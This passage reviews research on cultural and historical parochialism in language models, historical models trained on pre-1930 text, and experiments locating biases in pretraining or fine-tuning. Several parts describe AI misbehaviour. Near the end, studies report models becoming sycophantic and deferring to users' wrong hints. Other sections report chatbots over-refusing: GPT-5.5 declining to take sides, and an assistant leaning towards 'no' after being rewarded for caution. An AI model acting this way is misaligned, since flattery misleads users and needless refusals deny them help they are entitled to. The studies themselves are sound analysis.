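Many of the human baselines so far came from the United States, so they can't reveal parochialism that a model shares with Americans. Researchers use international surveys to look for it.

The main source for these comparisons is the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. Its latest wave covers 93,728 people in 64 countries, interviewed between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). Researchers ask a model the survey's questions and measure how far its answers are from each country's.

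Researchers often describe the results of these surveys as *WEIRD*, which stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The psychologists Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan popularised the term in 2010, when they criticised their field for drawing conclusions about humanity from studies of such societies.

### Measuring the distance to a country

The *Wasserstein distance* between two sets of answers is the smallest amount of movement that would turn one set into the other. Suppose that 10 percent of a country's people strongly agree with a statement, 20 percent agree, 30 percent disagree and 40 percent strongly disagree, while a model always answers "agree". To match the model's answer, the 10 percent who strongly agree and the 30 percent who disagree would have to move one step, and the 40 percent who strongly disagree would have to move two. That makes 1.2 steps per person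 on average. The most anyone could move is three steps, so the distance is 1.2/3 = 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The general formula is

W = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, summed over k = 1 to n − 1

where n is the number of possible answers, F(k) is the share of people who chose one of the first k answers, and G(k) is the same share for the model. In the example the three differences are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, which again add up to 1.2.

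No single answer could bring this distance to 0, because the country's people disagree. Even the closest answer, "disagree", is 0.27 away. A citizen picked at random would be 0.36 away from her own country on average, so a distance of 0.4 doesn't show that the model has a foreign outlook. Checking whether a model is closer to some countries than to others is more informative.

### The Western starting point

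*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of five GPT models with survey data from around the world. It used ten questions, on topics such as happiness, trust in other people and national pride, that place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. According to *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026), the models answered as a typical person of no stated nationality, and Tao's team put the answers on the same map and measured the straight-line distance to each country.

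All five models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that naming a country in the prompt brought the later models' answers closer to that country's values for 71 to 81 percent of countries, but did not remove the Western default. Eren and colleagues repeated the exercise with five openly available models, including Llama 4 and Gemma 3, and conclude that the finding holds for them too.

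"Western" is only a rough description of the pattern. In a study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu (summarised by Czolgowski and Iyasele), seven models' answers were closest to the values of the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and furthest from those of Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) ranked countries by their similarity to each of five older models and compared these rankings with the countries' rankings on each WEIRD trait. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.42 with political rights but only 0.17 with national income.

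The pattern can also change with the question. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) tested PaLM, a 2022 Google model, on whether it would object to homosexual neighbours. Its answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands.

### Asking for another country's view

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the way a user mentions a country affects a model's answers. They gave four models 101 survey questions for 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic and Jordan. One prompt only translated the question, and another added "I am from Jordan". A third told the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, and a fourth asked how someone from Jordan would answer.

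The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to the country's, compared with asking the plain question in English. Negative numbers mean the model's answers moved further from the country's.

| Model | Distance in plain English | Translation only | User names the country | Model plays a citizen | Model predicts a citizen's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | about 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
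| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 0.36 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | about 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced its distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable because the model gave only one answer to each question, while people within a country disagree. GPT-5.4's answers barely improved when a user only said where she was from, so it can represent other countries' opinions better than its ordinary answers suggest. Gemini's results are less certain because it gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction questions.

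The predictions improved most on religion. GPT-5.4 correctly placed the Arab countries well above the world average in religiosity, and China, Canada and Britain well below it. It did worse on trust in institutions, where it predicted much more trust than Indians report and failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents express. It also predicted that Argentinians and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic.

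The models did best where a country differs from the English-speaking world in large and well-known ways, which is also where a crude stereotype does well. Someone who knew only that Jordanians are religious would also get closer to the Jordanian answers. Wedgwood and colleagues cite earlier work by Durmus and colleagues in which naming a country in the prompt led a model to justify its answers with stereotypes. A better match therefore doesn't show that a model understands why people hold their views, or who in the country rejects them.

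### Training on a country's answers

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small open models on the survey answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. The models then answered as other survey respondents, described in the prompts by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Every model matched the real respondents better after training, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

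Real respondents scored 37.9 on diversity, a measure of how much answers differ between people from different countries. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training, and below 11 after it. One version of Gemma 2 fell to 0.5, so it gave almost the same answers whichever country it was representing.

The range of answers also shrank. Real people's answers covered 3.6 options per question on average, while the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of the respondents said they trusted them somewhat. Nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time.

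Part of the explanation may be that the scoring rewards a model for dropping minority views. On questions with ordered answers, a model gets partial credit for an answer close to a person's own. In the earlier example with four answers, a model that always said "disagree" would score 73 points out of 100 against the country's people. A model that reproduced their full spread of opinion, without knowing who held which view, would score only 64.

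A model could avoid this trade-off if it could predict a person's opinions from a description of her. But in research by Hu and Collier that Czolgowski and Iyasele cite, such descriptions explained less than 10 percent of the variation in most tasks that called for subjective judgment. If a model is given only that a respondent is a married Nigerian woman of 40, its safest prediction is a common or middling answer. Averaging people's answers can help with factual questions, but here it removes the differences that the model is supposed to represent.

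Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data did not prevent the flattening, so Western respondents did not cause it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training squeezes cultural information into a narrow part of the network, but they present this as an interpretation, not proof of a cause. They did not test large commercial models or training on human ratings.

### Models built outside the West

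People might expect a model's answers to match the values of the country where it was built. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested Gemma3-12B from the United States, Bielik-11B from Poland and Qwen3-4B from China on a single question, how important God is in one's life on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times for each of 63 demographic groups in the United States, China and Slovakia. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which is missing from the latest wave of the survey.

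No model was closest to its own country. Qwen did worst on Chinese groups, with a distance of 0.436, the largest in the study. More than half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, while Qwen tended to answer 7 or 8. Bielik and Gemma were both closest to the Chinese groups. The researchers attribute this to Chinese respondents mostly agreeing on the question, which makes them easier to match for a model that keeps giving the same answer.

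This is weak evidence about models from different countries, because it rests on one question and Qwen is about a third the size of the others. The study's description of Gemma also conflicts with the figures. The study describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every group. The average answer in China is 2.8, so a model that did this would be more than 0.4 from China, but the reported distance is 0.199.

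Wedgwood and colleagues tested three models made for particular languages, and none predicted local opinion better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. When they asked Jais, an Arabic model, to predict a citizen's answers, its answers moved further from Arab opinion, while those of all four general models moved closer. YandexGPT-5-Lite, a Russian model, improved by 0.010 on Russia, compared with 0.081 for GPT-5.4. Airavata, a Hindi model, did about as well as Claude on India. Jais and YandexGPT are small, with 8 billion parameters each, which may have limited their performance.

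The languages in the training text may matter more than the developer's nationality. BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages, was the least WEIRD of the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Its answers were still more similar to those of democratic countries, with a correlation of 0.30. The raters' nationality could also have an effect, but these comparisons of finished models can't isolate it.

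Correcting a model's poor fit with some groups can also shift the problem to others. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik on answers to non-religious questions from its five worst-served groups, all American. The distance between its answers and theirs on the question about God fell by 16.8 percent, but its worst-served groups were then all elderly Chinese.

### Personal advice in ten countries

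People rarely ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires, but they do ask for personal advice, such as whether to leave a marriage. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on behalf of users in ten countries. Some prompts were in the local language, some named the country, and some did both. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the study compared these scores with those derived from the World Values Survey.

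On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The table shows the gap for each country, calculated from the study's published averages. These gaps differ by at most 0.02 from those the study reports.

| Country | Advice | Survey score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
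| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata singles out Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but India ranks fifth on these figures. The advice to Indian users was the least individualist of any country's. American users received advice that was more individualist than their own survey score would predict, so the gap can't be explained simply as American values applied to everyone else.

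The study attributes the negative gap for Japan to an outdated stereotype of a group-minded society. The advice itself gives little support for this, since it scored almost the same for Japanese users as for Mexican users and slightly higher than for Chinese users. Japan stands out because its survey score is the highest of the ten countries.

The survey scores may also be unreliable. Jeripity Venkata uses question 75 of the survey to measure views on gender roles and question 71 to measure attitudes to authority, but Wedgwood and colleagues class both as questions about trust in institutions. The two studies also label the questions Jeripity Venkata uses for divorce and obedience differently. If Wedgwood and colleagues have the right labels, Jeripity Venkata compared eight of the ten dilemmas with the wrong question.

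The scale is doubtful too. Several countries have a survey score of exactly 1 or 5 on a question. The study says this is because the national average falls at the very end of the answer scale, but that would require every respondent to have given the same extreme answer. The scores look more as if they were rescaled so that the lowest country got 1 and the highest got 5. If so, a 4 for a country doesn't mean the same thing as a 4 for a piece of advice, and the size of the gap between a country's score and the advice's score means little.

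The advice scores don't depend on the survey, and they suggest that models lean towards personal choice for users in nearly every country. But the dilemmas make this result more likely. In one, a newly married woman wants to keep her job, but her husband and both families expect her to give it up. In another, a doctor has recommended therapy to someone whose family objects. An adviser who listened to either person would probably support the choice that counts as individualist. The models that scored the advice also had each user's country as input, which may have affected their scores.

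### When a closer match is a worse answer

A country's average survey answer shows what its people think, but not whether they are right. Zhou and colleagues report that in the World Values Survey, 91 percent of New Zealanders but only 23 percent of people in Tajikistan said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife. GPT-3.5 answered "never". To match opinion in Tajikistan, it would have to say most of the time that such beatings can be justified, which would make its advice to a Tajik woman much worse.

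Zhou and colleagues looked for this conflict across the whole survey. Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of violations, at 11.9 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for Qwen and 15.6 percent for BLOOM, the least WEIRD models. The researchers conclude that representing more cultures increases the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs.

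This comparison is weaker than it looks, because GPT-3.5, described in the study as the most WEIRD of the five models, had a rate of 13.9 percent, almost the same as Qwen's. The Universal Declaration is arguably a product of Western thought, so the study also used charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. The pattern reversed under the Southeast Asian declaration, with rates of 16.7 percent for GPT-3.5, 14.2 percent for BLOOM and 13.7 percent for Qwen. GPT-4 was also one of the three judges, so it helped grade its own answers.

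Some of the answers counted as violations described a practice without endorsing it. For example, the judges flagged the answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections. A model that correctly reported election abuses would score worse on this measure than one that denied them.

The question about wife-beating shows that cultural fit and human rights can conflict, though the statistics don't establish how often they do. Local opinion deserves more weight where nobody's rights are at stake, for example on how often adult children should visit their parents. Even there, the person asking may hold a minority view. Someone who wants advice on refusing an arranged marriage is already going against what her family expects, and an adviser who repeats the national average would be taking her family's side.

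Johnson argues that AI evaluations should describe distributions of values and reveal assumptions rather than give a single verdict. This is good advice for researchers, but an asylum office still has to grant or refuse each claim.

### One outlook or many

These studies measure the outlook a model adopts when nobody tells it whose view to take, and how well it can describe other people's views when asked. The two are easy to confuse, but a model can have a parochial outlook and still describe others' views well. This is partly true of GPT-5.4, which predicts other countries' answers considerably better than it adapts its own answers to a user who names her country.

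A human official's own answers to the survey would also be far from those of most countries, and probably some way from those of her neighbours. She may know one or two other countries well and the rest only through stereotypes. None of these studies gave officials the same prediction task, so we don't know whether GPT-5.4 understands Jordanian opinion better or worse than the official who would otherwise decide a Jordanian's claim. The survey answers can't serve as a human baseline, because respondents were giving their own views rather than predicting other people's.

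Officials with different backgrounds can correct one another even if they share a nationality, and replacing them with one model also removes some of that variety of outlook. Asking the model to represent many cultures restores some of the variety, but the training experiments suggest that efforts to make the model more accurate can reduce it again.

How an official asks a model for help could matter for the applicant who dates events by harvests. If the official asks whether the story is credible, the model may judge it by the same expectation about dates that she has. If she asks how people in the applicant's region usually describe when something happened, the model is more likely to give her the knowledge she lacks. Its answer would probably describe the most common practice there, so she would still have to find out whether this applicant follows it.

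## Language models trained only on text from the past

Parochialism in time is harder to detect than parochialism between living cultures. An asylum applicant can tell an official that people in her region date events by harvests, but nobody from the year 2100 can tell the official, or the developers of a language model, which of today's common assumptions will later look like prejudice.

*Historical language models*, which are trained only on text written before a fixed date, offer an indirect way to study whether AI judgment escapes the parochialism of its training data. Readers today can compare such a model's judgments with what people came to think later. Suppose an asylum office in 1930 had consulted one about a man who faced prison at home for a relationship with another man. The officials and the model would probably both have judged him an ordinary criminal, since Britain, Germany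 and the American states punished the same conduct. Comparing their judgments would have revealed no problem, but many readers today would see one immediately. If a model's moral outlook depends on when its training text ends, present models probably have similar limits, which readers today are badly placed to notice.

Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 is a poor substitute for training one only on text from the past, because the modern model has already learned what happened next. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) compares such a model to a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 and can't forget the war that followed.

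### Three models and their cutoff dates

The largest historical model for which details are available is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date.

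They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on present-day web text. Because the twins differ only in their text, any difference in their answers must come from what the text contains or how clean it is. The modern twin does better on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap, and bad scans may explain some of the rest. In one experiment, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages.

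In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters that they trained on 54 billion tokens of text. The text ends in 1913, the year before the First World War began, and nearly all of it comes from library books. They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that Göttlich and others built in Zurich. These models have 4 billion parameters each and were trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946.

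A language model trained on text up to a cutoff year also reflects the outlook of earlier years. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) makes this point about talkie, whose texts come from various years up to 1930. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from the nineteenth century, so what it writes about marriage might be closer to the views of 1860 than to those of 1913.

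### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues used a program to discard documents containing phrases from after 1930, but it missed some. An earlier, smaller version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his laws, and the current version can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their texts, but still found knowledge of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 in TypewriterLM. They traced this to a series that began before 1913, because the library catalogue gave every volume the date of the first. The Ranke-4B team also worries about such errors. In an online exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), a team member explains that the team drops documents of doubtful date and assumes the latest date when several are possible.

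To measure leaks, Luo and colleagues asked the models about more than 1,700 historical events. The version of talkie trained for conversation gave some correct information on 0.9 percent of the events after its cutoff, and TypewriterLM did so on at most 0.6 percent. These rates are low partly because the models recall little even about events before their cutoffs. For those earlier events, TypewriterLM gave a correct account with the right year at most 6.2 percent of the time, and talkie 34.5 percent.

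Leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because they can't be identified by a date or name. Fine-tuning is an obvious way for them to enter. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it to get higher scores from a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finally trained it on conversations with another, Claude Opus 4.6. The scores were for following instructions, not for moral views, but Levine and colleagues say that this feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After it, the smaller version wrote in lists, like a present-day chatbot. Moral attitudes could pass from a modern model to talkie in the same way.

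TypewriterLM's fine-tuning is stricter because every example answer may use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped choose which examples to keep, so they could have favoured passages that sound reasonable today. Göttlich and colleagues report they fine-tune Ranke-4B only on text from before each cutoff. They also claim such models reproduce the moral judgments of their period more reliably, but their article gives no measurements to support this.

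### Moral judgments from 1930 and 2026

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie's moral judgments with those of GPT-5.5. The study was designed to test whether talking to talkie would weaken the common belief that people used to be more moral, not to test the models' morality. In the main task, 240 people in Britain and the United States guessed how one of the two models would complete sentences about moral questions.

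To prepare this task, the researchers asked each model to judge twelve practices, including contraception, the death penalty, paid work for married women, sex before marriage and women in high political office. They sampled 25 answers per practice and chose one to represent the model, favoring the verdict it reached most often. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve practices. For example, talkie judged marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

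Ten out of twelve is not an estimate of how often the models disagree about morality in general, because the researchers deliberately chose contested questions and took four of the twelve from a shortlist of those on which American opinion had changed most. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to choose, because it had declined to take a side in 94 of 300 earlier answers. Answers from talkie were divided on euthanasia and on hitting children who misbehave.

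It is also unclear how well talkie represents its own time. Eight of the questions came from old Gallup polls, and talkie took the same side as the public on five of them. Coin tosses would match at least five of the eight polls 36 percent of the time. Gallup began polling in 1935, after talkie's cutoff, and asked some of these questions as late as the 1960s, so a mismatch might mean that opinion had changed by the time of the poll. The study also describes talkie in one place as fine-tuned to follow instructions and in another as not, so we can't tell whether the feedback from Claude could have affected its verdicts.

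The participants' reactions support the idea that people see the limits of another period more easily than their own. Those assigned to talkie rated how much people of a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, giving an average of 5.49 out of 7 before the conversation and 4.66 after it. The fall was much smaller among those who talked to GPT-5.5, from 5.54 to 5.39. But participants who talked to talkie were not clearly more likely to say they had reconsidered their own values. They questioned it about women, race and homosexuality, where they expected it to be wrong. Participants generally found GPT-5.5 familiar and close to their own views, though some thought it had a liberal bias.

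Historical prejudice also appears in models trained on Polish text. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained small models on writing from 1800 to 1918 and warns that they produce antisemitic statements. At most 0.38 percent of the training text came from a known source of later writing, so modern text is unlikely to explain these statements.

### Novels from seven decades

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, followed changes in attitudes over a shorter period. They fine-tuned modern models on 593 bestselling novels, using a separate copy for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Each copy then completed sentences about people in various roles, 50 times per sentence. For four of these roles, the table shows how often Llama 3 70B described the person as belonging to a particular group.

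| Decade of the novels | Chief executive is a woman | Woman is engaged to a woman | Mathematician is Black | Person defacing a monument is Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 2% | 28% | 22% |
| 1960s | 4% | 0% | 26% | 34% |
| 1970s | 8% | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 1980s | 4% | 0% | 22% | 36% |
| 1990s | 12% | 6% | 28% | 26% |
| 2000s | 12% | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| 2010s | 22% | 12% | 6% | 48% |

The first two columns move in a direction most people would call progress, but the last two show fewer Black mathematicians and more Muslim vandals. If these answers reflect the novels, training a model on more recent text would reduce some prejudices and strengthen others.

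The evidence that they reflect the novels is mixed. The rise from 8 to 22 percent was from 4 answers to 11, so chance could account for part of it. The researchers also found that chief executives did not appear in the 1950s novels at all, so the 1950s copy must have combined the books' attitudes with what it had learned earlier from modern text. It probably did the same for mathematicians, because more than a quarter of its mathematicians were Black, which is hard to believe of 1950s bestsellers.

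Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from the books rather than the original models, because three different models showed similar patterns after fine-tuning. All three usually made nurses women and chief executives men. But averaged over the seven decades, the chief executive was a woman in 10 percent of Llama's answers and 26 percent of those from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, although both were fine-tuned on the same novels. That gap is larger than the change in Llama's answers between the 1950s and the 2010s.

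### What this implies for present models

The argument from old models to present ones depends on a model's outlook following the text it was trained on. The twins provide the best-controlled evidence for this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 to test whether models give a higher probability to the answer from the period than to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie succeeded on 39.5 percent of the questions that required filling in missing words, and its modern twin on 18.2 percent. On questions that asked for a short passage from a particular social point of view, the figures were 24.9 and 13.6 percent.

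This test mostly measures knowledge of a period and its language, and only partly its values. Giving the twins the twelve questions from Yakura's study would test values more directly. It would also have fewer confounds than comparing talkie with GPT-5.5, which is far more capable and was fine-tuned differently. For instance, GPT-5.5's frequent refusal to take sides may come from its developer's choices rather than from the text of its time.

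One objection is that talkie doesn't show what people in 1930 thought. Yakura and colleagues point out that the ability to write, publish and preserve texts was unevenly distributed, so the surviving record overrepresents educated people with connections to institutions. Some views that seem typical of the period may therefore have been typical only of that class. This weakens conclusions about 1930, but it isn't a reason to worry less about current models, because their training text is not a fair sample of humanity either.

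The limited ability of the historical models is a more serious problem for the argument. On a test of everyday common sense that Luo and colleagues ran, talkie scored 49.8 percent, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 48.8 percent. Participants in Yakura's study often pointed out to talkie that it supported equality in general but not for particular groups. Present models may be better at noticing such conflicts on their own, so talkie's failures don't show that present models are equally bound to their time.

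A model trained only on a period's text can learn more than the majority opinion of the time, because old texts also contain the arguments of people who disagreed with their contemporaries. In one of Underwood's examples, a colonial report of 1882 credited a British official with introducing Western education to India, while an Indian historian wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced it first. A model trained on English text up to 1930 could have learned both accounts. Nineteenth-century text also includes arguments against slavery and for women's suffrage.

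Getting a model to use the better argument is difficult. As the theory of imitation predicts, a model that tends to give the most common answer will rarely give a reformer's view unless someone asks for it. Always adopting the reformers' view wouldn't work either, because some reformers were badly wrong. Before 1930 many educated reformers in Britain and the United States supported eugenics, including the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit. Today's text presumably also contains moral arguments that will prevail, along with many that won't deserve to. Present models do have an advantage over talkie, because they have learned from nearly another century of people criticising and changing their own views.

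### Testing whether a model can reason beyond its period

An experiment could test this directly by training a capable model on text up to, say, 1800, without any help from modern models. Researchers would ask it about practices that most writers then accepted and most people now reject, and let it reason at length before answering. They would train a second model without the reformers' writings to see whether that model could work out an objection for itself. They would also ask about reforms that people later regretted, so that a model could not do well merely by opposing whatever was customary.

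This design treats today's moral views as the correct answers, which is itself parochial. A second version would avoid that by testing only for consistency. Researchers would show the model that one of its verdicts conflicts with a principle it has endorsed, and see whether it changes the verdict, gives up the principle or finds a relevant difference between the cases. They would also need to test it with bad arguments of the same length, because a sycophantic model would change its answer in response to those too.

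The papers that introduced talkie and TypewriterLM do not include such an experiment, and neither does Yakura's study. But Levine and colleagues ran a comparable test in programming, where answers are easy to check. They showed talkie a few example programs in Python, a language invented decades after its cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it correctly wrote the decoding function, which required changing a plus sign to a minus. All its other successes were also very short programs or small changes to the examples. This is some evidence that a historical model can go slightly beyond its period when the answer depends on logic.

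*ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024) poses a related moral challenge, using nine centuries of text and 18 historical models. One of its tasks, PG-Predict, is to develop methods that anticipate moral progress. The aim is to keep AI from entrenching present moral blind spots. The other tasks concern following values as they change and managing how human and AI values influence each other.

However, a program could predict a change in moral opinion without having a good reason for the change. If support for a practice has been falling for a century, the program could predict that it will keep falling without any view of whether the practice is wrong. Applied to the novels, the same method would predict more women in charge of companies and also more suspicion of Muslims. The program would need a moral standard to call only one of these changes progress, and the trends don't provide one.

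## Experiments that trace a bias to its stage of training

Comparing a finished model with people can show that both have a bias, but not where the model got it. To find out, researchers have to change one stage of training, keep the others the same and see whether the bias changes. The talkie twins, for example, are two models that differ only in their pretraining text. Pretraining a large model twice costs too much for most research groups, so they usually start from models that companies have already pretrained and vary the later stages.

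### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues chose two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, because their developers have published the training data and methods. OLMo's set of fine-tuning examples, Tulu-2, contains conversations between users and an assistant. T5's set, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single instruction and answer.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on its own set three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and the starting values of some parameters. Some biases changed a lot. T5's scores for in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group, were −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 on the scale from −1 to 1 described earlier, so only one of the three runs produced a strongly biased model. Someone who compared two of these models without knowing about the seeds might well have attributed the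 difference to the training data.

Next, the researchers swapped the sets, training OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three runs each. If the example answers caused the biases, models trained on the same examples should score similarly. If the biases came from pretraining, each model should keep its pattern after the swap. The researchers tested 32 biases, and the table gives the average scores for three of them.

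| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depended on the pretrained model and hardly at all on the examples. So did belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, which had opposite signs in the two models. Loss aversion depended on the examples. Both models showed it after learning from Tulu-2, and neither did after learning from Flan. This pattern could be chance, because the scores varied between runs and a few of the 32 biases might show it by accident.

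To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models. Their figures imply that models with the same pretraining were about 11 percent closer than models with different pretraining. Models that had learned from the same examples were only about 4 percent closer than those that had not, and random grouping gave a difference of about 1 percent.

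They conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Pretraining did have more influence than the examples, but that doesn't mean it explains most of the variation. Their *silhouette score* measures how well a grouping separates the models, from about 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining and 0.028 when they grouped them by examples. A score of 0.104 is better than chance, but the groups still overlap heavily.

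The experiment can't show which aspect of pretraining matters, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in their training text. The same pattern appeared in six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are much more alike, so design is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers did not trace any bias to particular texts, so their result is only indirect evidence that models pick up these biases from human writing.

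### Biases that only the chatbot showed

Cheung and colleagues came to a different conclusion about moral advice. Their fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, only the chatbot showed strong omission bias and a strong lean towards "no".

Centaur had also gone through fine-tuning, so fine-tuning as such doesn't produce these biases, and the cause must lie in what developers train a chatbot to do. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, calls the result paradoxical, since the company was training the model towards what it and its users considered good behaviour. Centaur was trained on the choices of ordinary people, who have some omission bias themselves, yet it showed less of this bias than a model trained to be a good assistant.

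The study covers one family of models. It also can't separate the effect of example answers from the effect of ratings, because the chatbot had learned from both.

The two studies made different comparisons, so they may not actually disagree about whether pretraining or later training causes bias. Itzhak and colleagues compared fine-tuned models to find out what makes their biases differ. Cheung and colleagues compared a model before and after it became a chatbot. Pretraining could determine which bias appears even if later training is necessary for it to appear at all.

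The scores for belief bias on valid arguments fit this account. The pretrained versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03, so neither had much bias. The fine-tuned versions that their developers released scored −0.32 and 0.50. Fine-tuning made the bias visible, and the swap suggests that its direction came from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues call the underlying tendency a *latent bias*. They assumed it exists when they designed the experiment and did not measure it directly.

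The models may have scored low on bias before fine-tuning because they could hardly answer multiple-choice questions. On a general knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing gets 25 percent right, pretrained OLMo got 28.6 percent and pretrained T5 got 23.0 percent. A model that answers almost at random will show little bias, just as the program that picked options at random showed none on average. Any study that finds a bias only after fine-tuning has to rule out this explanation.

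The stage of training that produces a bias also depends on the kind of bias. A company that wants a cautious assistant may reward refusals and advice to wait, and this caution could easily spread to the assistant's answers to moral dilemmas. The company has no similar reason to reward anchoring.

### What the pretrained model already contains

The best evidence for latent tendencies comes from looking inside the models. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B." They traced the effect of these hints to *attention heads*, the components that determine which earlier parts of a text influence the next word. In most models, four kinds of hint worked largely through the same few heads, which the pretrained model already had.

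Most of the pretrained models followed hints in plain text. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 200 ordinary example answers, none of which contained a hint, the heads became active in conversations too. So a model can start deferring to users even if no rater rewarded flattery and no example demonstrated it. A person who writes "I think the answer is B" is often right, so using such remarks helps a model predict text, but in a chatbot the same habit becomes sycophancy.

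*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports an apparently contradictory result, that pretrained models almost never followed misleading cues in its tests but their fine-tuned versions did. The form of the prompt may explain the difference, since it had a large effect in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. The pretrained Qwen model was an exception, and its history complicates the attempt to separate stages of training. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so habits from one model's fine-tuning could reach the next model through its pretraining text.

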